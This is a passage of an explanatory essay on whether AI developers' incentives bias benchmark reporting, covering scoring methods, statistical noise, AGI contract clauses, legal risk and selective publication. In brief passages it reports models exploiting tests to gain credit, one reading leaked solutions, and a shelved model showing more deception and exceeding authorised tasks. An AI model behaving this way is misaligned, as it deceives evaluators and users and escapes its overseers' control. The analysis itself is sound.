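# Do AI developers' incentives bias benchmark reporting and capability claims?

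## What a benchmark score is and what biased reporting would mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Two well-known examples are GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real bugs from software projects for a model to fix. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it usually publishes a table of the model's scores on many benchmarks, often beside its rivals' scores. The new model's scores are self-reported, meaning that its developer ran the tests. An independent score is one that someone else obtains for the same model on the same benchmark.

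Researchers, customers, investors and journalists use the benchmark scores that AI companies report for their own models to judge how fast AI is progressing and which company leads. Because these companies profit when their models look good, people suspect that the scores are inflated. Assessing that suspicion requires some knowledge of how scores are produced, because most ways to inflate a score involve technical choices that are a necessary part of any evaluation.

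### From a set of tasks to one number

To test a model on GPQA Diamond, the tester puts each question in a prompt, sends it to the model, extracts the chosen letter from the reply, compares it with the answer key and averages the results over all the questions. Even this short procedure varies between testers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four popular pieces of testing software and found that each worded the prompt differently and that their default settings for the randomness of the model's answers varied. These differences had little effect on one model's score, which ranged from 74% to 80% under various prompts and settings. Chance could explain a spread of that size on so short a test.

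SWE-bench Verified leaves more room for the test setup to affect the score, because the model opens files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. It works through a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), which is the software, prompts and tools used to run a model on a benchmark. The harness determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can still see, and when it must stop. According to Epoch AI, switching harnesses on this benchmark changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison on the related SWE-bench Pro, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own.

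Such figures may overstate what a harness does in general. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that changing the harness moved the same model's score by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The amount of text the model processed per solved task varied much more, by up to 40 times. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that most harness comparisons rest on a single run. Its own reruns showed real effects only for particular pairings of model and harness, and the direction of the effect varied from model to model. A good harness therefore doesn't raise every model's score by a fixed amount, but a developer that tries several can find the one that suits its own model.

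Reasoning effort is the amount of computation a model may use before it answers, and raising it usually raises both scores and cost. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that at its highest setting the model took about 44 minutes per task and cost $26.54, a price few customers would pay for routine work. The score table in OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives "the maximum at any effort" for each test.

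Even the computing resources available during a test can change a benchmark score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* held the model, harness and tasks constant on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the limits on resources such as memory. The loosest limits produced a score 6 points higher than the tightest.

The next step is grading, where a model may earn credit by taking a shortcut. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR, an independent evaluator that estimates how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after METR's reviewers disallowed the successes in which the model had exploited the test.

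### Three scores for one model

Models answer the same question differently on different tries, so a tester must also decide how many attempts to allow and how to combine them. Single-attempt accuracy, often written pass@1, is the chance that one try succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Best-of-several, or pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right. Under majority voting, the model answers several times and the tester grades the most common answer.

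Suppose a model takes a five-question test three times, and whenever it gets a question wrong twice, it gives the same wrong answer both times.

| Question | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Share right | Majority vote | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | 3/3 | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | 2/3 | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | 2/3 | right | right |
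| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | 1/3 | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0/3 | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 60% | 40% | 60% | 53% | 60% | 80% |

The model's single-attempt accuracy is 53% (8 right answers out of 15), its majority-vote score is 60% and its best-of-three score is 80%. All three are correct, but *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns testers that such scores measure different things. Best-of-several suits work where a user can easily check each attempt, such as code that comes with tests, or where one success is enough, as for an attacker. It is of little use to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. Majority voting needs no answer key, but it can lower the score on a question. Question 4 earns a third of a point on average across single attempts but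 nothing under the vote.

Testers usually estimate pass@k from more than k tries. They collect n tries, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that k tries drawn from the n would include at least one success. *Lecture 12* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives the formula as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Question 4 had one success in three tries, so its pass@2 is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. Pass@2 for the whole invented test is 73%.

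The number of attempts a model is allowed can change its score substantially. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while its predecessor scored 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI labelled both kinds of score. A table that set one company's four-attempt score beside another's single-attempt score would be useless as a comparison, even if every score in it were accurate.

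### How far chance alone moves a score

The questions on a test are a sample of all the similar questions its makers could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies between samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for right-or-wrong questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. If a model's true rate is 80%, the standard error on a 200-question test is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. In 95% of such tests, the score would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or between about 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

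Comparisons between models are even less certain. If two models both score near 80% on separate 200-question samples, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4 points, so a lead must reach almost 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, some of the random variation cancels out, and with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the required lead falls to about 5.5 points.

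In June 2026, the company Mercor published results on its own coding benchmark in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Three models scored 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8%, each with a margin of error of about 6 points, so their order is close to meaningless. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5%, 20 points above the next model, and that kind of chance variation does not plausibly explain so large a gap.

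Scores also vary when the same system repeats the same test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an unchanged system's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Many published improvements are 2 or 3 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Scores on small tests vary more. When *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated an identical run on 15 tasks, the score went from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

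Which of these errors matters depends on the claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) separates accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Someone who claims only the first has to account for variation between runs, but not for chance in which questions the makers chose. Most people who quote a score mean something closer to accuracy on the wider set.

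### Bias

Noise pushes a score up about as often as down, whereas bias is error that tends in one direction. Across many models, noise alone would leave published scores above independent ones about half the time, while upward bias would leave them above most of the time. A developer that runs a noisy test five times and publishes only the best result turns noise into bias, even if it alters no answers.

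But even if developers' scores are consistently higher than independent ones, that does not prove biased reporting, because independent testers also make errors, many of which lower scores. Epoch AI found that companies hosting other firms' models sometimes cut answers short or returned errors, which count as wrong answers if the tester does not catch them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safety filters blocked some questions or passed them to a weaker model when outsiders tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

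Some of the agreement between published and independent scores may result from how testers check their work. The International Network advises testers to check that their first results roughly match the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible advice for catching faults in the setup, but it also means that a tester whose score is lower than the developer's will search harder for a mistake than one whose score matches.

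A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the safety researcher Chan discusses OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. OpenAI split the task into five stages, applied a statistical correction suited to five unrelated tests, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belonged to one task and that their total score did show a significant effect.

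### Four different faults

Complaints about benchmark reporting tend to run together four faults that need different evidence.

A published figure is false if the developer did not obtain it, or did not obtain it under the conditions stated. A false figure need not be the result of bias. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the model's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies it, because the card gave the wrong effort level for the model's best result on one test. A worse case is IQuest-Coder, a small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer then discovered that the test environment contained the projects' later history and that the model had read the solutions there, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The grader did return that number, but it was not a valid score on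 the benchmark, and it had already drawn wide attention.

A score can also be accurate but unrepresentative. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using a prompt that made the model reason step by step. The rival models' scores shown beside it came from runs without that prompt. Chan notes that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as its rivals. The caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but not the method used for the other models.

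The next fault is claiming more than a score shows. Psychologists call a test valid when it measures what it is supposed to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies that standard to benchmarks of abstract abilities such as "reasoning". GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an abstract-reasoning benchmark, is a striking result, but The Next Web (2026) observed that most of the attention went to a claim of artificial general intelligence (AGI) attached to the launch. If AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, the score cannot establish it alone, even if accurate.

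Finally, others may misread a sound figure. Anyone who ranks Mercor's three tied models in order ignores the margins of error printed beside them. Experts can make such mistakes too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a university institute, reports that up to 42% of the questions on popular benchmarks are invalid. Its chart labels this figure "Precision@50", which ordinarily means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that were faulty. If that is what the label means here, the share of invalid questions in the whole benchmark could be much lower than 42%, and no developer contributed to the confusion.

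### The argument in four premises

The charge that commercial interest distorts what the public learns about AI can be set out like this:

1. Developers gain by appearing to be ahead.
2. They have discretion over what they publish.
3. They use that discretion in their own favour.
4. The public is misled as a result.

If developers gain from appearing ahead, customers, staff or investors should respond to scores, especially to small leads. Evidence that buyers ignore published scores, or that the penalty for exaggerating usually outweighs the reward, would count against this premise. Stanford HAI's finding that the gap between the top models has narrowed could support or weaken it. A small lead may now be worth more as publicity, or buyers may have turned to price and reliability.

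Discretion is the easiest of the four to establish. The harness, effort level and number of attempts all affect scores, and NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Evidence against discretion would be tests where these choices hardly affect scores, or tests that an outsider runs under fixed rules on questions the developer has never seen. GPQA Diamond comes close to being a test of the first kind. The degree of discretion therefore varies between tests, and it is greater where models act over many steps.

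The main question is whether developers use their discretion over testing and reporting in their own favour. Evidence that they do would include published scores that mostly exceed independent ones under matched conditions, poor results that were withheld, or settings that change whenever a change helps. Evidence against bias would include differences from independent scores that fall about equally in both directions, or developers publishing results in which their own models lose. There is some evidence against bias. Epoch AI found that most self-reported GPQA scores agree closely with its own runs, and OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra shows the model scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, compared with 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. A few admitted losses are weak evidence, though, since a table with none would look suspicious. Even if bias were proven, it could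 come from enthusiasm for one's own work rather than commercial incentives. A comparison with researchers who have a model to promote but nothing to sell would help distinguish the two.

Developers mislead the public if people hold wrong beliefs about AI because of what developers published. Surveys can show that people's beliefs are wrong, but tracing those beliefs to developers' reports takes more evidence, such as an experiment in which some readers see a developer's table and others see independent results. If readers already discount company claims, biased reporting might do little harm. The public could also be badly wrong about AI even if every published score was sound, if other people distorted the scores when repeating them.

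## What developers gain and lose by exaggerating

The first premise of the charge of bias is that developers gain by appearing to be ahead. The sums at stake are large and easy to document, but they are harder to link to benchmark scores, because a company with high scores usually has a good product too, and customers may be paying for the product.

### Customers, staff and investors

Anthropic's finances show why a developer might worry about what buyers think from one month to the next. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing, while its customers can leave whenever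 they like. Mowshowitz's newsletter analysis of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

A company in that position can't afford a weak model for long. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a rough patch in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. (Other possible causes were Anthropic's data-retention terms and a seasonal dip.)

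Yet one of those unpopular models, Opus 4.8, had excellent scores. PitchBook (2026), an investment-research firm, noted that it led the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with 69.2%, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had a stronger model on sale by the end of the quarter. Still, if Mowshowitz is right about the cause, a lead of more than 10 points on a respected benchmark did little to change users' opinion of the model once they had worked with it.

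In a Futurum Group survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, cited in the firm's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, the leading measures of success with AI were better productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). But these measure how a purchase turned out. Even a buyer who cares only about costs must first decide which models to try, and a table of scores is an easy way to draw up the list. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarks became a marketing tool precisely because people use them to choose models. They list praise, downloads, citations and trust as the rewards of a record score, but don't measure any of these.

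The evidence on hiring is thinner. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and credited Anthropic's culture. Those engineers don't seem to have been choosing their employer by its benchmark scores. But Meta went on an expensive hiring drive in mid-2025, after its Llama 4 models were poorly received. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had an obvious interest in making Meta look desperate. A company that seems to be falling behind may have to pay more for talent.

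Investors respond to apparent progress on a much larger scale. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion when the magazine profiled it in December 2025 to $965 billion by June 2026. Anthropic raised $65 billion at the higher valuation. Most of that rise presumably reflects revenue, but PitchBook's analysts did cite Anthropic's lead on SWE-bench Pro when they rated how durable its advantage was. They then played the lead down, saying that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months and that the real advantage is Claude Code, a coding product that customers have built into their systems and would find costly to replace.

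Stock market investors are becoming a direct audience for developers' capability claims. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to list next year, after Anthropic. Share prices can move sharply in response to a capability claim. In January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with scores close to OpenAI's and a far lower reported training cost. The reported cost probably frightened investors more than the scores did, but it mattered because the scores were so close. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came out, prediction markets marked the company down by only about 4%, which Mowshowitz attributes to traders already knowing that its models had slipped.

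A reputation for capable models brings in money, but the evidence that a benchmark score does so by itself is weak. A developer may not need strong evidence, though, because chasing a score is cheap. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top the ARC-AGI benchmark. If a top score raised a $965 billion valuation by 0.1%, the gain would be $965 million. Even an effect this small is a guess, but the possible gain is large enough to justify spending a few hundred thousand dollars.

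### Contracts that depended on AGI

OpenAI once had a more direct reason to claim progress, because its main contract tied money to the arrival of AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

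The contract therefore needed a definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but lawyers could dispute which work counts and how much of it is "most". In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. No benchmark score would have met the 2023 definition, but a profit forecast might have, because the definition required only the ability to earn the money.

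SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that the companies have revised their contract at least three times since the start of 2025. The first revision ended Microsoft's exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider. The later ones changed how achieving AGI would affect each company.

| Date | How the parties would establish AGI | What depended on it |
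|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No public test | Microsoft's licence covered "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Revenue share, exclusive rights, access to research methods |
| February 2026 | No change | No change |
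| April 2026 | No test in the announcement | Revenue share no longer depends on AGI |

Under the October 2025 terms (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, but its licence to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early finding of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. The terms moved the final decision from OpenAI to the panel, which gave OpenAI a reason to build a persuasive case and Microsoft a reason to doubt it.

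OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that payments would instead run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence remained valid until 2032 but became non-exclusive. Microsoft published a matching statement. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Some smaller provision may survive, since the announcement doesn't mention the expert panel or the research rights. But the payments that gave OpenAI its clearest motive no longer depend on AGI.

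Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. But a wish to stop paying Microsoft cannot be the commercial reason for any AGI claim that OpenAI has made since April, including the one attached to the GPT-6 Astra launch.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have created the opposite arrangement, in which OpenAI would receive money for making progress. The two companies agreed in February 2026 that Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and $35 billion later. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the second payment could depend on an AGI milestone or a stock-market listing. OpenAI referred only to "certain conditions". GeekWire later found in Amazon's filings that Amazon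 would have to pay if OpenAI went public or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred, but Amazon had redacted the definition of that event.

Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". This doesn't rule out an AGI trigger, as GeekWire thought it did, because a deal could pay out at AGI without stopping there. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon disclosed on July 31 that it had invested the full amount. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not gone public and that Amazon did not identify any milestone. But the contract also let Amazon buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, so the payment is not evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI or any other milestone.

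### When it pays to work on the test

Even without such contracts, a developer has to decide how much of its effort should go into making a better model and how much into making the model score better. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set this out as an economic model. A company's payoff is

R(s) − C(e_q, e_b) − κ(ℓ)

where s is its benchmark score and R(s) is the reward that the score brings. The company can put effort e_q into genuine quality and effort e_b into work specific to the benchmark, and C is the cost of the two together. It can also spend effort ℓ, at a cost of κ, on influencing the benchmark itself.

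The figures in this example are invented, because Esposito and Zhang give no worked example. Suppose a developer has $1 million left to spend before a launch. Spending it on improving the model's quality would raise the benchmark score by half a point. Spending it on benchmark-specific work, such as practice on tasks that closely resemble the test, would raise the score by 2 points but make the model no more useful. Each point brings in $1 million of new business. Improving quality also brings in further business, because customers who find the model useful stay and buy more.

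| Extra value of a point of real quality | Return on quality work | Return on benchmark work | Return on benchmark work with a 10% risk of a $6 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $1.4 million |
| $3 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $1.4 million |
| $5 million | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | $1.4 million |

In the top row, quality work earns $1 million, half through the score and half through satisfied customers, while benchmark work earns $2 million. The two would earn the same if a point of real quality were worth an extra $3 million. The last column adds a one-in-ten chance that someone exposes the practice and costs the developer $6 million in lost business. Benchmark work still earns more in the top row, and would until the chance of exposure passed one in six. In practice, each kind of work yields less the more a company does of it, so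 most companies would do some of both.

In the model, a company's influence raises the weight a benchmark gives to questions that favour the company, and raises it more when the benchmark's makers give way easily. For example, if a benchmark is half coding and half writing, a developer that scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing ties at 70 with a rival that scores 60 and 80. If coding counted for 60% of the total, the first developer would have 72 and the rival 68, without any change to either AI system.

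Whether it is profitable to influence a benchmark's weights depends on how easily its makers can be influenced. Suppose shifting a weight by 10 percentage points raises a company's score by 2 points, each worth $1 million. If $1 million of influence (funding, advice, a supply of questions) shifts the weight by only 2 percentage points, the company must spend $5 million to gain $2 million. If it shifts the weight by 10 percentage points, the same gain costs $1 million. If each point of score is worth $3 million, even the $5 million effort is profitable, because it brings in $6 million. This example illustrates Esposito and Zhang's fifth proposition, that the incentive to influence a benchmark grows with the stakes and with the benchmark's susceptibility. They add that a company would rarely need to alter weights openly, because deciding which questions to include has the same effect.

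Incentives also explain why benchmarks may be easy to influence. A good benchmark benefits everyone who relies on its scores, but its makers receive only a fraction of that benefit, so they spend too little on keeping it sound. Once models can answer most of the questions, only the hardest ones still distinguish the leading models, and few experts can write replacements. Developers are still rewarded for high scores after those scores have stopped being a good measure of quality.

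The model has an important weakness as evidence for the first premise, because it assumes the point in dispute, that rewards depend on the score. In the model, developers gain from quality only through the score. (The extra value of real quality in the table is an addition to the model.) Esposito and Zhang also did not estimate the size of the reward. Their data cover the wages of expert question writers and come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and would profit if developers and governments bought more of their work. The model is still useful for identifying the quantities that matter. Developers gain from exaggerating when customers are slow to notice real quality and testers are unlikely to catch the exaggeration, and both conditions vary from one market to another.

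### The price of getting caught

Anyone can check a public benchmark score by rerunning the test soon after a model goes on sale, and rivals have good reason to do so. An exaggerated score can also draw criticism long after the launch. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, conceded in an interview that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit", and Branford and Kraft quote him more than a year after the model's release. Exposure is much less likely when the result comes from a private test or a setup too expensive for outsiders to repeat.

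Buyers can also discover for themselves that a claim was exaggerated. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings of less than 10% from AI. Customers who expected more may cut their spending or switch to a cheaper model. But they may blame AI in general, or their own staff, before they blame the developer whose benchmark scores persuaded them, which weakens the deterrent to exaggeration. If they blame AI in general, the developer's competitors may lose sales too.

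Companies that exaggerate their use of AI also risk penalties under US law, which regulators have begun to enforce against such claims. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. They allege that Nate advertised that AI completed purchases when contractors did the work by hand.

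Two consumer-protection cases come closer to benchmark reporting. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. Workado had trained the model for academic writing but sold it as a general-purpose detector. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the state's attorney general concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

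The most recent cases involve a leading developer, but they concern safety. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". None of these cases depended on a benchmark score published by a leading developer.

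That may be because most questionable scores are unrepresentative rather than false. Fraud law deals much better with false statements than with unrepresentative ones. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the central clause of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but that a half-truth can. A developer that never publishes its weak results is therefore probably safe. One that prints its own best-of-four score beside a rival's single-attempt score, without labeling the difference, has told something like a half-truth. An investor who sued would still have to show that the comparison mattered to the share price and that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly.

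Going public gives a developer more to gain from looking good, but it also raises the legal risk of exaggerating, at least in documents that investors can sue over. A company is liable for a materially false or misleading statement in its S-1 even if the mistake was innocent, and the legal protection for listed companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore faces more legal risk from a claim in its S-1 than from the same claim in a launch post.

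### Reasons to look less capable

Developers also have reasons to hide what their systems can do. Several have promised to take stricter precautions once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, so a result just below the threshold saves them money and time. Esposito and Zhang note that regulators increasingly rely on benchmark results when they sort AI systems by risk, so a high score on some tests can put a system in a higher-risk category. A company that has found a faster way to build models would also rather its rivals didn't know.

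Anthropic faced these pressures in the autumn of 2026. On November 5, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. In a separate review that month, METR found that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration.

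Anthropic's official account of its progress claimed less than the evidence supported. METR did not establish why. Anthropic may have been cautious about an uncertain estimate, or it may have wanted to stay under a threshold, though it did give METR the access needed to find the fault. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the material could accelerate other developers, which is consistent with either worry about a dangerous race or a desire to protect its lead.

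Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In its amended S-1 of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. This wording puts the acceleration mostly in the future, though METR had estimated five days earlier that progress had already doubled in speed.

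It is hard to tell whether commercial interest encouraged exaggeration or understatement in that sentence. Regulators see AI that speeds up AI research as a hazard, but investors may see it as the main attraction. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making this feedback loop the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. A company can therefore be tempted to exaggerate this capability in one document and understate it in another.

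In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters relayed The Wall Street Journal's account on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception than before and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

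OpenAI clearly did not give in to launch pressure in this case, but how much it gave up by resisting is less clear. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the gap lasted weeks. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, particularly for a company that several states were about to sue over safety. A harder test would be a model that sold well and was unsafe only in ways that customers never see.

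### Whether warnings are advertising

Some critics think that even developers' warnings about AI's dangers are a sales technique, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. When OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the full version for fear of misuse, several researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. OpenAI described it as an experiment in how to publish risky research, and released the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Branford and Kraft are similarly sceptical of talk of human-like reasoning, because the people who promote it also profit from it.

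In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to obtain regulation that would suit it and damage start-ups. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic tries to speak honestly about risks as well as benefits, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among its most important customers. This is a reasonable answer to Sacks, but a weaker one to the charge that such warnings are marketing, because a company can be honest about a danger and still profit from the attention.

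Anthropic's S-1 is a partial test, because its readers are the people such advertising would most need to reach. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert who said this was not an ordinary technology risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

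The length of a company's risk disclosures proves little, however, because companies list every risk they can think of, since a disclosed risk is harder to sue over. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum is second on Mills's chart, with 50,400 words, and it has no comparable catastrophe to advertise. Mowshowitz read the text itself and made the opposite complaint, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, tries to sound like a normal company and plays down the danger "quite a lot". If the warnings were mainly a pitch to investors, it would be strange to play them down in an S-1. A defender of the charge could reply that lawyers write S-1s, and that the advertising happens in interviews and essays, where a striking claim carries less legal risk.

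METR's review is better evidence because it compares what Anthropic published about a risk with what the internal data showed. A company that exaggerated dangers to impress the public would probably overstate how much AI was accelerating its research, but in August Anthropic understated it. One report from one company can't show how the whole industry behaves, and a firm might exaggerate distant dangers while downplaying present ones.

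Developers' warnings about AI can also be used against them in court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that the suit relies in part on company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

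## Choosing which benchmarks to publish

A developer can avoid the legal risk of a false statement by publishing only accurate scores, but still mislead readers through its choice of benchmarks. Hundreds of benchmarks exist, and a launch table has room for perhaps 20 or 30 results. As *GardenBench* (2026) points out, developers can publish scores only for the benchmarks on which their models do well.

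### Four tests out of ten

Suppose a company runs its new model A and a rival's model B on ten tests under identical conditions, then publishes the results of only four. The scores in this example are invented.

| Test | Model A | Model B | A's lead | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 92% | 86% | +6 | yes |
| Science questions | 88% | 84% | +4 | yes |
| Short coding problems | 84% | 78% | +6 | yes |
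| Use of software tools | 72% | 68% | +4 | yes |
| Long coding projects | 44% | 60% | −16 | no |
| Cybersecurity | 35% | 51% | −16 | no |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 61% | −15 | no |
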